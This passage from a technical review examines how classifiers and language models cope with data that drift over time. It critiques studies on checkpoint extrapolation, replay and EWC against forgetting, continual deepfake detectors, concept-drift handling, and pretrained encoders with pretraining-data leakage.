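$$\Delta^2(1-\alpha)^2+v\big[(1+\alpha)^2+\alpha^2\big]$$

and the best step is

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\Delta^2-v}{\Delta^2+2v}$$

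Without noise, the best step is 1. At Δ = 0.2 it is 0.5, and at Δ = 0.1 it is 0, so the developer should not extrapolate. At Δ = 0.05 it is −1/3, which gives two thirds of the weight to the latest period and one third to the period before it. A small negative step therefore averages the two checkpoints, which is the right choice when they differ more because of noise than because of drift.

The weights of neural networks have another source of noise, since different weights can produce the same classifier. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with input weights 1 and −1. If the units swap places, the weights become −1 and 1, but the function stays the same. Averaging the two sets gives weights of 0 and 0, and a network that always outputs zero. A line through two such sets of weights does not describe any change in the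 data.

Madaan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data in which the true coefficients follow a smooth curve. Extrapolation worked well for a linear model, whose coefficients have only one correct value, but not for a small neural network that fitted the data equally well. Starting each model from the previous one keeps successive weights close together. This improved every method in the language experiments, but extrapolation still did not outperform the latest checkpoint. Two more elaborate versions, which learned a typical change from the whole series of checkpoints, did not succeed either.

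### Why downscaling helped with text but not with classification

Downscaling was the only alternative that did not make the language models worse. In a two-year test of summarisation with the smaller model, it lowered perplexity from 7.58 to 7.56 on average and from 7.66 to 7.59 in the second year. Taylor extrapolation raised the average to 9.27. The improvement from downscaling is tiny compared with the performance lost by not updating, but it has a plausible explanation.

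When a developer keeps training a model on new data, its weights tend to grow. Larger weights widen the gaps between the scores for different words, which makes predictions more confident. The model is wrong more often on future text, and confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. Multiplying the weights by 0.957, the factor for the smaller model, makes predictions less confident.

Suppose a model chooses between two words, scoring its choice 4 and the other word 0, and is right 90% of the time. Its choice gets a probability of 98%, and its perplexity is 1.52. Halving both scores lowers the probability to 88% and the perplexity to 1.39, because each mistake now raises perplexity less. The same word still has the higher score, so accuracy stays at 90%.

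That is probably why downscaling made no difference on Wild-Time, where the measure is accuracy. In a simple network without constant terms, shrinking all weights by the same factor never changes which class has the highest score. In other networks it can, but a factor close to one should rarely do so. Madaan and colleagues say downscaling performs below par on these datasets, yet its scores are practically identical to the latest checkpoint's. They also report that an α of 1.0 was consistently best on Wild-Time. If this refers to downscaling, the method left the model unchanged.

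Downscaling may therefore help a developer who needs realistic probabilities, but it does not show which direction the data are moving in. The study also used one factor α for all months, although its procedure calls for choosing α again in each period, so it is unclear how strictly the choice depended on past data alone.

### How far the negative result reaches

The study is good evidence against extending a line through two checkpoints of a large network, but weaker evidence against the earlier methods. Madaan and colleagues did not test gradient interpolation, DRAIN or Koodos, arguing that these need special architectures or too much computing power for large models. Their objection about future data also does not apply to gradient interpolation, which Nasery and colleagues tuned on the last training period. The simulation by Madaan and colleagues suggests that extrapolation can work for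 a small linear model with a long, smooth history.

The rules of the test also prevented the methods that combine checkpoints from using old examples to make the checkpoints more compatible, although many developers can go back to stored data. The comparison did include cumulative training.

Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, allow stored data and reach a more positive result. Their method works as follows:

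1. Train a base model on all past periods together.
2. Fine-tune it briefly on each period, from the latest to the earliest, while limiting how far the weights can move. This gives one "expert" per period.
3. Describe each expert's difference from the base model by its position along a few main directions of change.
4. Forecast the position for the future period with a standard time-series model.
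5. Average the experts' weights, giving more weight to those closest to the forecast.

The forecast only determines each expert's weight in the average. The result is still an average of past models, so unlike Taylor extrapolation, it does not go beyond them. Averaging these experts is much safer than averaging separately trained networks because they all come from the same base model and stay close to it.

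On all seven datasets, including four from Wild-Time and two from CLEAR, the method was more accurate on future periods than ordinary training, but it used about a third more computation. The following averages over these datasets show where the gain came from.

| Version | Accuracy on future periods |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all past periods | 72.66 |
| The same, then fine-tuning on the latest period | 74.10 |
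| Equal average of all experts | 74.61 |
| Average weighted by the forecast | 75.76 |

Almost half of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the latest period, which requires no forecast and resembles the best policy in Ji and colleagues' experiments. The forecast improved on an equal average of the experts by 1.15 points. The main comparisons do not include an average that simply gives recent experts more weight, so some of this gain may come from recency alone. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the training periods, accuracy fell by 0.5 points on portraits and 1.6 on satellite images. The order was therefore useful, but this result also does not show whether the benefit came from following a trend or from favouring recent data.

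They also tried a stricter setting, in which the data arrive one period at a time and the developer keeps only 10%. Their method beat sequential training on all seven datasets, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. This conflicts with any broad claim that nothing can beat the latest model, although the method uses old examples, which Madaan and colleagues did not allow. DRAIN showed no clear advantage in the same test. On portraits, where the researchers could run it in full, it scored 94.71, against 94.72 for sequential training.

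LoTiC, a newer method from *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026), reduces how many numbers must be forecast to predict a model's future weights. It builds on LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a large model by learning a small correction to each weight matrix. LoTiC keeps most of the correction fixed over time and forecasts only a small core. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with an 8 by 8 core, it forecasts 64 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The paper reports that LoTiC performed best in 14 of 15 settings, with models of 66 million to 8 billion parameters.

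LoTiC weakens the argument that such forecasts are impractical for large models. But one of its most striking results, near-perfect accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter model, comes from the rotating crescents, where the trend continues by design. A stronger test would compare LoTiC with a regularly fine-tuned model on real data, over many cutoff dates, to include periods when the trend stopped or reversed.

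## What does updating on new data erase, and what prevents it?

Without a reliable forecast, developers have to keep a classifier current by training it further as new data arrive. Training on the new data alone takes the least compute, but it can erase what the classifier learned from earlier periods.

### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the old data, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 1, which the model produces with weights of 1 and 0. In the new data, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 0, but the model outputs 1. Both weights affect this output equally, so gradient descent lowers both by the same amount until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The output for the new input is now correct, but the output for the old input has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

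Weights of 1 and −1 would have given the correct output for both inputs, so the model had enough capacity to keep the old knowledge. Either pair of weights gives zero loss on the new data, and gradient descent stops at the first solution it reaches.

Classes missing from the newest period are especially at risk of being forgotten. For each training example, the usual loss raises the score of the correct class and lowers the scores of all the others. If a month of photographs contains no snow, every training step on that month's data lowers the score for "snow".

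### Replay, penalties, distillation and retraining

**Replay** adds stored old examples to each update. In the example above, adding the old input to the training set brings the weights to 1 and −1. Most methods choose which examples to store by reservoir sampling. A buffer with room for M examples stores the first M. After that, the nth example enters with probability M/n and replaces a stored one at random. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer, so after 50,000 examples, a buffer of 1,000 holds about 2% of the examples from each period.

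Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, also tried a "harmonic" buffer, which favours recent data by shrinking each period's share as it ages, in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their figures imply 16,000 examples from the latest past period, 8,000 from the one before and about 5,300 from the one before that. After 24 updates, the buffer would hold about 60,000 of 768,000 past examples.

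**Elastic weight consolidation** (EWC) stores no examples. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old data:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here θ* are the weights after the old training, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and F_i is the importance of weight i. To estimate F_i, the developer measures how sensitive the log-probability of the label is to a small change in that weight, squares this sensitivity and averages it over the old data. In the two-weight example, the old output depends only on the first weight, so the penalty holds that weight at 1 and lets the second move to −1.

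EWC treats each weight separately, which is often wrong. If the old input had been (1, 1), raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount would have left the old output unchanged, but EWC would still have penalised both changes.

**Distillation** trains the updated model to reproduce the old model's outputs and predict the new labels. The old model's outputs contain more information than a label, for example that a picture is probably a cat but might be a fox. The developer can compute them on new inputs without storing old data, but they can then conflict with the new labels. In the two-weight example, the old model outputs 1 for the new input, but the label is 0. DER++ stores the old model's outputs with each example in the replay buffer, so the developer doesn't have to keep the old model.

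**Full retraining** uses the whole archive at every update, which is the cumulative training of earlier sections.

| Remedy | Extra storage | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A buffer of old examples | Training on the replayed examples |
| EWC | Two numbers per weight | One pass over the old data to measure importance |
| Distillation | The old model, or its outputs | Running the old model, unless its outputs are stored |
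| Full retraining | The whole archive | Grows with every period |

For a network with 10 million weights, EWC needs 80 megabytes of storage, about as much as 800 photographs of 100 kilobytes each, so replay does not necessarily take more space. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, argue that storage costs negligibly little compared with training. They also doubt that deleting old data protects privacy, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from a model's weights.

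Computation is usually the tighter limit. Over ten equal periods, training only on each new period processes ten periods' worth of data, while retraining on everything each time processes 55 (1 + 2 + … + 10). Replay with a buffer the size of one period processes 19.

### Seven years of deepfakes

Deepfake detectors, which identify fake or manipulated images and videos, need frequent updates because new generators keep appearing. Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, simulated 80 months of updates with six datasets in order of release. The first four, from 2018 to 2021, contain manipulated or generated faces. COCOFake (2023) has 1.2 million images of everyday scenes, and CIFAKE (2024) has 120,000 small pictures of objects and animals, half of them real.

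Each month, a detector trained on 10, 20 or 50 batches of 16 images. The researchers tested four small networks that can run on a phone and eight update strategies:

- naive updating, without any protection against forgetting;
- replay and EWC, separately and together;
- DER++;
- ESMER, which adjusts the influence of stored examples according to the model's errors on them;
- CLS-ER, which combines replay with two slowly changing copies of the model, with and without EWC.

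With different settings, this came to more than 600 runs. Two metrics summarise them. If AUC(C_t, D_i) is the score on dataset i of the detector at time t, then

$$\text{C-AUC}(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}\text{AUC}(C_t,D_i),\qquad \text{FWT-AUC}(t)=\frac{1}{|U_t|}\sum_{i\in U_t}\text{AUC}(C_t,D_i)$$

where S_t is the set of datasets released by time t and U_t the set of those still to come. The first metric therefore covers the diagonal and backward side of the drift matrix, and the second covers the forward side. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing achieves.

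The table gives the results for one of the networks, MobileNetV4, with 50 batches a month. The final AUC is measured on the test sets of all six datasets at the end of the simulation.

| Strategy | Final AUC | Mean C-AUC | Mean FWT-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.871 | – | – |
| CLS-ER with EWC | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.482 |
| Replay with EWC | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.504 |
| EWC | 0.806 | 0.753 | 0.499 |
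| DER++ | 0.746 | 0.778 | 0.518 |
| ESMER | 0.741 | 0.664 | 0.528 |
| Replay | 0.740 | 0.752 | 0.521 |
| CLS-ER | 0.703 | 0.569 | 0.492 |
| Naive updating | 0.593 | 0.702 | 0.515 |

The best strategy closed over 90% of the gap between naive updating and full retraining. The ranking of the others is less informative, partly because plain replay had a buffer of only 10 batches here, compared with 50 for the other methods. The ranking also changed with the network. On ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, CLS-ER without EWC came first with a final AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.960 for full retraining.

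Fontana and colleagues write that every strategy outperformed naive updating, but their results include seven exceptions among 84 comparisons. Six of these occurred with 10 batches a month, when there was little data to learn from.

The naive detector still received some old examples during updating, because the simulation kept drawing on older datasets to imitate what circulates online. Each dataset was half as likely to be selected as the next newer one, so once all six were available, the newest had a 51% chance of selection and the oldest 1.6%. Training on new data alone might have erased more.

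The reported saving in computing time over full retraining is a factor of about 155. Most of this comes from using fewer images. Full retraining took 100,000 steps of 96 images, or 9.6 million, while the monthly updates drew at most 64,000 images from the stream, 150 times fewer. A model retrained from scratch on 64,000 images from the whole archive would have been a useful comparison.

### Does every generator leave a unique trace?

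None of the strategies helped with future datasets. The mean FWT-AUC stayed between 0.47 and 0.57 for every network, strategy and batch number in the main results. Fontana and colleagues conclude that each generator leaves a unique signature, so no detector can recognise the next generator's images without further training.

However, the datasets don't isolate the effect of the generator. CIFAKE shows single objects rather than the everyday scenes in COCOFake, its images are much smaller, and its real photographs come from a different source. Any of these differences could cause a detector to fail.

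One pair of datasets counts against the explanation that detectors learn a signature of each generator. Fontana and colleagues list the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, for CIFAKE and for part of COCOFake. If the explanation were right, detectors trained on COCOFake should have recognised many of the fakes in CIFAKE. Yet across all 618 settings, the highest AUC on any next dataset was 0.594.

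The paper also fits a formula for how quickly transfer fades, 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54^k, which gives 0.515 after three steps. The 0.54 is the average ratio of the score two datasets ahead to the score one dataset ahead, after subtracting 0.5 from both. This ratio is unstable when scores are so close to chance. If the score two datasets ahead changes from 0.51 to 0.52, the ratio doubles, and if it changes from 0.51 to 0.49, the ratio becomes negative.

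Pellegrini and colleagues obtained much better forward transfer with 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024. They added four generators at a time, in order of release, and tested each detector on the next four. Even with naive updating, the average AUC on the next four ranged from 80% to 92%, depending on the network. EfficientNet-B0, a lightweight network, scored 87%, so Fontana and colleagues' use of small networks probably doesn't explain their near-random scores.

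Other differences could explain this. Each step in the larger benchmark added 16,000 images from four generators and 16,000 real images, and generators released close together often use similar designs. Training choices also had a large effect. Milder distortions of the training images, combined with up to three rounds of compression to imitate social media, raised the average score on future generators from 90.1% to 93.3%. With a single round of compression, the score was 92.3%. Training for four passes instead of one raised it to 93.7%. With both changes, the best network reached 97.4%. Detectors can evidently learn traces that several generators share, although Pellegrini and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance dropped sharply when generators changed to a very different design.

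### What replay saved

Pellegrini and colleagues also compared ways to update the detectors. The scores below are AUCs in per cent, averaged over their four networks. The last column shows the average resources each update used relative to training on the whole archive.

| Update policy | Past generators | Next generators | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, starting from the current weights | 96.2 | 90.1 | 100% |
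| All data, starting from the original pretrained weights | 93.3 | 86.7 | 100% |
| Harmonic replay | 94.9 | 89.2 | 43% |
| Balanced replay, 20,000 images | 94.3 | 88.4 | 36% |
| Balanced replay, 10,000 images | 93.8 | 88.2 | 30% |
| New data only | 91.0 | 87.1 | 23% |

The balanced buffers have a fixed size and hold equally many images from each generator. On future generators, harmonic replay scored within a point of training on the whole archive. Over all eight updates it needed about 37% as much training, because it saved the most on the later, larger updates.

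When trained on new data alone, detectors lost about five points on past generators, far less than the naive detector lost in the other study. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, lost ten points, but DINOv2, a much larger network, lost only three.

Replay improved performance on both past and future generators, but some of the improvement may come from additional training. The policies with more old data also took more training steps, and Pellegrini and colleagues found that longer training alone improves forward transfer. Similarly, by the last update, a detector that keeps its weights has trained on the oldest images nine times, whereas one that starts from scratch has trained on them once.

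### When forgetting is right

All these remedies rely on old knowledge still being correct, which it may not be under concept drift. In the earlier property news example, a replay buffer would still contain articles about dwelling houses labelled "relevant" after the reader had bought a house. EWC and distillation would also preserve the outdated answers.

Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, propose to forget selectively. Their method, AMR, checks each known class that reappears in new data:

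1. Run a fixed pretrained network on the stored images of the class and on the new ones, and record how uncertain it is about each image. The measure is the entropy of its predicted probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k.
2. Compare the two sets of values using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.
3. If the gap is too large to be chance, delete all stored images of the class and fill their places with new ones.
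4. Train on the new data and the buffer together, then update the buffer by reservoir sampling as usual.

Reservoir sampling alone would replace old images too slowly. A buffer of 5,000 images split among ten classes holds about 500 per class. Ashrafee and colleagues estimate that 100 new images of a class would replace only about ten of its old ones. Even this estimate assumes that every new image enters the buffer, which becomes less likely as the stream grows.

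In the main experiments, a network learned CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, two classes at a time. Once or twice during training, the researchers scrambled the pixels in images of the classes it had already learned. "Full relearning" in the table means training on all the new images of the changed classes. The figures are final accuracies in per cent for plain replay with a buffer of 5,000.

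| Adaptation | No change | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 47.6 | 36.1 |
| AMR | – | 73.9 | 65.3 |
| Full relearning | – | 75.3 | 63.2 |

With a quarter of the new labels (1,250 images per changed class instead of 5,000), AMR was about as accurate as full relearning. It was less reliable with small buffers and many classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, AMR with a buffer of 500 lowered the accuracy of one replay method from 10.7% to 7.3% after two changes.

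The experiment does not show that deleting old images caused the improvement. By Ashrafee and colleagues' count, the version without adaptation received no new labelled images, whereas AMR received 1,250 per changed class. Adding these images while keeping the old ones might have worked as well. Scrambling the pixels leaves the labels correct, so in this report's terms the change is covariate shift. Deleting the old images made sense only because the classes never returned to their original appearance.

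After the data drifted twice, plain replay had lost 30 points of accuracy with a buffer of 5,000 and only 5 points with a buffer of 500, but it was still more accurate with the larger buffer. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a large buffer ties the model to outdated images. However, the model with the small buffer also had less accuracy to lose, since it scored only 34% without any drift.

To test natural drift, the researchers used CLEAR, Lin and colleagues' collection of Flickr photographs, and replaced images of known classes with ones taken eight to ten years later. This lowered accuracy by only about one point for each of three replay methods. AMR then raised it by 3 to 9 points, much more than the drift had lowered it, which again suggests that much of the gain came from the additional labelled images. AMR matched or beat full relearning for two methods and was six points behind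 for the third.

The detector was also much less effective on these photographs, detecting only about half of the changes, so the researchers replaced it with one that compares the images' features directly. Uncertainty is a weak signal when a label's meaning changes. If the reader's "relevant" articles switch from dwelling houses to holiday homes and the fixed network is equally uncertain about both, the test will miss the change. Ashrafee and colleagues add that gradual drift can delay detection, and that deleting a whole class may discard variants that are still current.

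### A natural stream of photographs

Cai, Sener and Koltun (2021), in *Online Continual Learning With Natural Distribution Shifts*, studied learning and retention in a single continuous stream of data, without artificial tasks or unlimited time to train on each one. Their dataset, CLOC, contains 39 million Flickr photographs, and Jain and Shenoy later used it to test learned decay. The model receives the photographs in chronological order and predicts where each new batch of them was taken before training on that batch. Its online accuracy is its average score on these predictions.

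Online accuracy has a serious flaw, because consecutive photographs often come from the same place. Hammoud and colleagues built a classifier that ignores the images and always predicts the most common location among the last ten, and it was right 17% of the time. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) reports that ordinary training on shuffled data reaches 10% to 20% on held-out photographs. That paper's own method almost doubled the best earlier online accuracy, but it used the unfiltered measure, so part of the gain could come from repeating recent locations.

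*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) explains that Cai and colleagues had partly guarded against this by scoring only the first new album in each batch. Hammoud and colleagues instead test on photographs 16,384 places further along the stream, where the image-blind classifier does no better than chance. They call the result near-future accuracy.

The new measure, near-future accuracy, reversed the ranking of update policies. A model that trained only its last layer, on only the latest photographs, had an online accuracy of 27%, compared with 14% for a model that replayed past photographs at random. But random replay was well ahead on near-future accuracy, and it scored 18% on held-out photographs from the whole stream, compared with 1% for the model trained on the latest photographs. Hammoud and colleagues found the same pattern in a stream of landmark photographs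 and conclude that retention and adaptation are closely linked.

The "near future" is very near, though, because the 39 million photographs span about a decade and 16,384 of them cover only a day or two on average. The researchers chose the shortest gap that removed the shortcut, to keep the change in distribution as small as possible. Their results are good evidence against fitting a model too closely to its latest batch, but they don't measure how well the model will do years later.

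### Do retention and forward transfer move together?

Retention and forward transfer often improve together because many features, such as the shape of a roof or a trace that several image generators share, help with both old and new data. But one can change without the other. Detectors that Pellegrini and colleagues retrained from the original weights scored 93.3% on past generators, compared with 91.0% for detectors trained on new data alone, but did no better on future generators.

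Hammoud and colleagues also report exceptions. On the landmark photographs, models trained on batches that were half recent and half random did about as well on the near future as models trained on fully random batches, but worse on the past. On CLOC, when computing time was very short, a nearest-neighbour classifier had the best retention, though two other methods had better near-future accuracy. This classifier compares new photographs with stored ones and has no weights to overwrite.

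In Fontana and colleagues' study, better retention did not improve forward transfer. But the forward transfer scores were all near chance and had little room to vary, so this is weaker evidence that the two are independent than the Wild-Time results on paper titles. There, sequential fine-tuning beat ordinary training on future titles even though it gave up the protection against forgetting that old examples provide. A good score on old data therefore does not show that a classifier will do well on later data.

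## Do pretrained models hold up better over time?

Many developers now start with a network pretrained on a large general collection of images or text instead of training a classifier from scratch. They use their own labelled examples either to train the network further or to train a small classifier on top of the frozen network. Both the labelled examples and the pretraining data can become outdated. Pretraining might slow the loss of accuracy as the labelled examples age, but old pretraining data might also reduce accuracy. If so, developers have to decide whether pretraining again on newer data is worth the cost.

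For the yearbook portraits, pretraining on a wide range of images can provide features, such as jaw shape, that stay useful when hairstyles change. But the small classifier still learns from the old labels which features to use. If the encoder's features include curls, the classifier can learn to rely on them as heavily as any other network would.

### Frozen encoders on a century of portraits

Holzinger and Colletti compared 12 networks trained from scratch on the yearbook portraits with nine frozen encoders. The networks trained from scratch belonged to four families:

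- multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which treat a picture as a plain list of pixel values;
- convolutional networks (CNNs), which detect small local patterns anywhere in the picture;
- ResNets, a deeper kind of convolutional network;
- vision transformers (ViTs), which relate patches of the picture to each other.

A linear classifier with 770 to about 4,000 parameters was trained on top of each frozen encoder, using all the data up to each of 104 years. A drift matrix was then filled in for every model.

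The frozen encoders lost 7.9 to 10.4 points of accuracy between current and future years, compared with 12.3 to 13.9 for the CNNs and ResNets, but the encoders were also much less accurate to begin with. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models. The last column is the drop in accuracy divided by the amount by which the model's initial accuracy exceeded 50 per cent, the accuracy of guessing.

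| Model | Pretrained | Current years | Future years | Loss in points | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large CNN | No | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| Large ResNet | No | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| Medium ViT | No | 76.2 | 66.1 | 10.1 | 39% |
| Small MLP | No | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt | Yes | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP | Yes | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 | 39% |
| DINOv2 | Yes | 72.5 | 62.7 | 9.8 | 44% |
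| DINOv3 | Yes | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti attribute the difference to the cues each network uses. In a large CNN trained up to 1970, the pixels with the most influence on the output formed two compact spots at the eyes, while in an MLP they were spread over the whole frame, including the background. They argue that sharp local cues make a network accurate in its own period but are the first to lose their meaning.

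A simpler explanation is that the encoders had less accuracy to lose. The small MLP, which had no pretraining, was the steadiest model. The three ViTs trained from scratch had about the same initial accuracy as the encoders and lost about as much, 8.0 to 10.1 points. As a share of their advantage over guessing, eight of the nine encoders lost more than any CNN or ResNet. ConvNeXt, the exception, lost slightly less than the large CNN.

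The measure of decay also has a flaw that affects every model. In a matrix of 104 years, the classifier trained on the first year contributes 103 future scores and the one trained up to the 103rd year contributes only one, while each classifier counts about once on the diagonal. The future average therefore depends mostly on early classifiers, which had few portraits to learn from. Suppose the data stay the same over three periods, and a classifier scores 60% on every period after one period of training, 80% after two and 90% after three. The diagonal averages 77% and the future scores average 67%, so the matrix shows a 10-point decay without any drift.

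Results at single cutoffs avoid this problem and don't show an advantage for the encoders. For classifiers trained up to 1944, the encoders lost 21.4 points on average and the CNNs 16.7. For those trained up to 1978, all families did better on later years than on 1978. At both cutoffs, and again at 2012, every CNN and ResNet was more accurate on future portraits than every encoder. The portraits were only 32 by 32 pixels, which may have disadvantaged encoders designed for larger photographs, so these results don't show that CNNs are generally the better choice.

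Holzinger and Colletti also ran two text tasks, but every network in them uses a pretrained encoder, because single periods had too few examples to train one from scratch. They compared linear classifiers, which receive one vector per text from the language model RoBERTa or a similar model, with larger networks, which process RoBERTa's separate word vectors.

In the first task, the models predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. The linear classifier on DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest decay in the study. Its squared error rose from 0.806 on current reviews to 0.849 on future ones. The error of a small transformer on RoBERTa rose about twice as much, from 0.686 to 0.776, but remained lower than the linear classifier's.

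In the second task, classifying scientific papers into seven subject categories, most models lost between 2.5 and 3.7 points of AUC. DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5 points, although it had started below most of the others. It was the steadiest encoder on reviews but one of the two least steady on papers, which suggests that stability is not a fixed property of an encoder.

### Photographs from 2007 to 2020

*Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data* (Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that pretraining helps. Its dataset, VCT-107, has 951,176 Flickr photographs in 107 classes, such as lions, laptops and skyscrapers. The researchers divided the photographs into five two-year periods between 2007 and 2020, trained a classifier on each period and tested it on all five.

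A ResNet-18 trained from scratch varied the most between periods. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, varied less, and a transformer pretrained with DINOv2 varied least. The two ResNets have the same architecture, so the difference between them comes from the pretraining or from freezing the weights. The researchers then trained linear classifiers on four encoders of similar size, using 200 photographs per class and period. For each encoder, the largest drop in accuracy between a training period and any other period was as follows:

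| Pretraining | Largest drop |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, with 1,000 classes | 9.0% |
| DINOv2 | 7.2% |
| ImageNet-21k, with about 21,000 classes | 6.7% |
| CLIP, on images with captions | 5.5% |

The DINOv2 classifier started out more accurate than the ImageNet-1k one and still lost less accuracy, so low initial accuracy doesn't explain all of these differences. The two ImageNet encoders share an architecture, so the difference between them suggests that a larger pretraining collection helped.

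Pégeot and colleagues also compared classifiers trained on the same DINOv2 encoder with either 200 or 20 photographs per class. Accuracy was lower on other periods than on the training period by an average of 3.8% with 200 photographs and 2.0% with 20. Using 20 photographs instead of 200 lowered accuracy by 5.2% on the training period but by only 3.3% on other periods. Pégeot and colleagues take this as a sign that strong pretraining handles temporal shifts well. Since the encoder was the same in both cases, it seems more likely that the classifier learned less about its own period from the smaller training sets. A slower decline is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless accuracy on future data is also higher.

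Classifiers also lost more accuracy on human-made objects than on animals and plants, whose appearance hardly changes. A bird classifier may need no update for years, even if its encoder does badly on photographs of phones.

A frozen encoder also makes updating safer, because new data cannot overwrite its features. The simplest method that Pégeot and colleagues tested stores the average feature vector of each class and assigns a new photograph to the class whose average is most similar to the photograph's features. It updates these averages with each new period. A running average that counts every photograph equally doesn't depend on the order of the periods, so it avoids the overwriting that occurs in sequential fine-tuning.

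Over five updates with DINOv2, this method averaged 92.6% accuracy on test photographs from all periods. RanPAC, a more elaborate method that also stores no photographs, reached 94.8%, slightly more than the 94.1% from retraining the linear classifier on all data so far. However, these methods reduced the losses only on past periods, not on future ones.

### When the pretraining data come from the future

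Suppose a researcher puts a linear classifier on DINOv2, trains it on photographs from 2008 and tests it on photographs from 2020. No developer could have built this classifier in 2008, since DINOv2 appeared in 2023. DINOv2's pretraining images may well include the phones and cars of 2020. The labelled examples are split by time but the encoder's pretraining data is not, so the result may be better than a developer would have achieved in 2008.

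The same problem affects the text tasks of Holzinger and Colletti. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, date RoBERTa's pretraining text to 2019, so a RoBERTa classifier that represents the year 2000 has an encoder pretrained on text up to 19 years newer. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that losses on scientific papers were small because the encoder had already learned the later vocabulary. A web crawl can also contain the answers, for example on a page that lists papers by title and subject.

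Such leakage probably explains only part of the stability of pretrained models. ImageNet dates from around 2010, so most of the photographs in VCT-107 are newer than the pretraining data of both ImageNet encoders, yet the ImageNet-21k encoder had a slightly smaller maximum loss than DINOv2. Leakage also doesn't prevent decay. In Wild-Time, the headline classifier lost 9 points on headlines from 2016 to 2018, although it used DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, and Longpre and colleagues date BERT's text to 2018. Even when an encoder is pretrained on recent text, the classifier on top of it can still have learned outdated links between words and news sections.

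VCT-107 also has a bias unrelated to dates. Pégeot and colleagues used DINOv2 to group similar photographs and had people label whole groups at once. The dataset may therefore favour photographs that DINOv2 represents well, which would raise DINOv2's score relative to other encoders.

A fair test needs an encoder with a known cutoff and test data from after it. *TiMoE* (2025) builds date cutoffs into the model. It pretrains a separate language model, or "expert", on each slice of time, and for a given date it combines only the experts whose training data are no later than that date. This prevents leakage from later slices, but each expert is trained on only part of the archive. The developer can add an expert for each new period without changing the old ones.

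For ordinary models, the official cutoff is only a rough guide to how recent their knowledge is. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* cites work showing that a language model's effective cutoff varies widely between sources of text. It also cites a 2026 study by Zhang and Stadie, which found that the drop in performance after a model's cutoff depends on how the benchmark was built. A drop can therefore partly reflect the benchmark's design as well as ageing, and finding no drop doesn't prove that a model is up to date.

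### Does the age of the pretraining data matter?

One can measure the effect of age directly by pretraining otherwise identical models on text from different years. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* does this for three collections of web pages that begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. For each year of each collection, the researchers trained a 411-million-parameter model on 8.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words). All models had the same amount of text, so differences between them cannot come from the size of the training set.

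If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t)$$

The second term is the loss of a model trained on the test year, so subtracting it removes the effect of that year's difficulty, much as a comparison within one column of the drift matrix does. An excess loss of 0.1 would mean the older model's perplexity is about 10.5% higher, because e^0.1 is 1.105.

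As mentioned in the first section, the excess loss grew with the gap between the training and test years, and it grew faster when the test data was newer than the training data. One likely reason is that a crawl from 2020 includes many pages written years earlier, so a model trained on it is also trained on some text from the earlier period, whereas a crawl from 2013 cannot include pages written in 2020.

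Some of the change between years has causes other than changes in how people write. In 2017, the organisation behind these crawls extended its coverage, and the number of different websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Text that a detector classified as machine-written also rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. These changes matter as much as changes in language to a developer who pretrains on such crawls, but they make it harder to tell how quickly language change alone makes a model outdated.

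The experiment measures how well a model predicts text, but classifying text may require much less. A model from 2013 would give a low probability to the name of a footballer who became famous in 2020. It could still place a headline about him in the sports section because of words such as "scores" and "final". Excess loss shows that the text has changed, but not whether the change affects a particular classification task.

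### New labels or newer pretraining?

Longpre and colleagues measured the effect on downstream tasks by pretraining four 1.5-billion-parameter models, one each on the 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 versions of a web collection. They fine-tuned each model on each training year of five tasks and tested it on every test year. This design separates the age of the pretraining data from the age of the labels, because a model pretrained on 2013 data can be fine-tuned on labels from the test year, and a model pretrained on 2022 data can be fine-tuned on labels that are years out of date.

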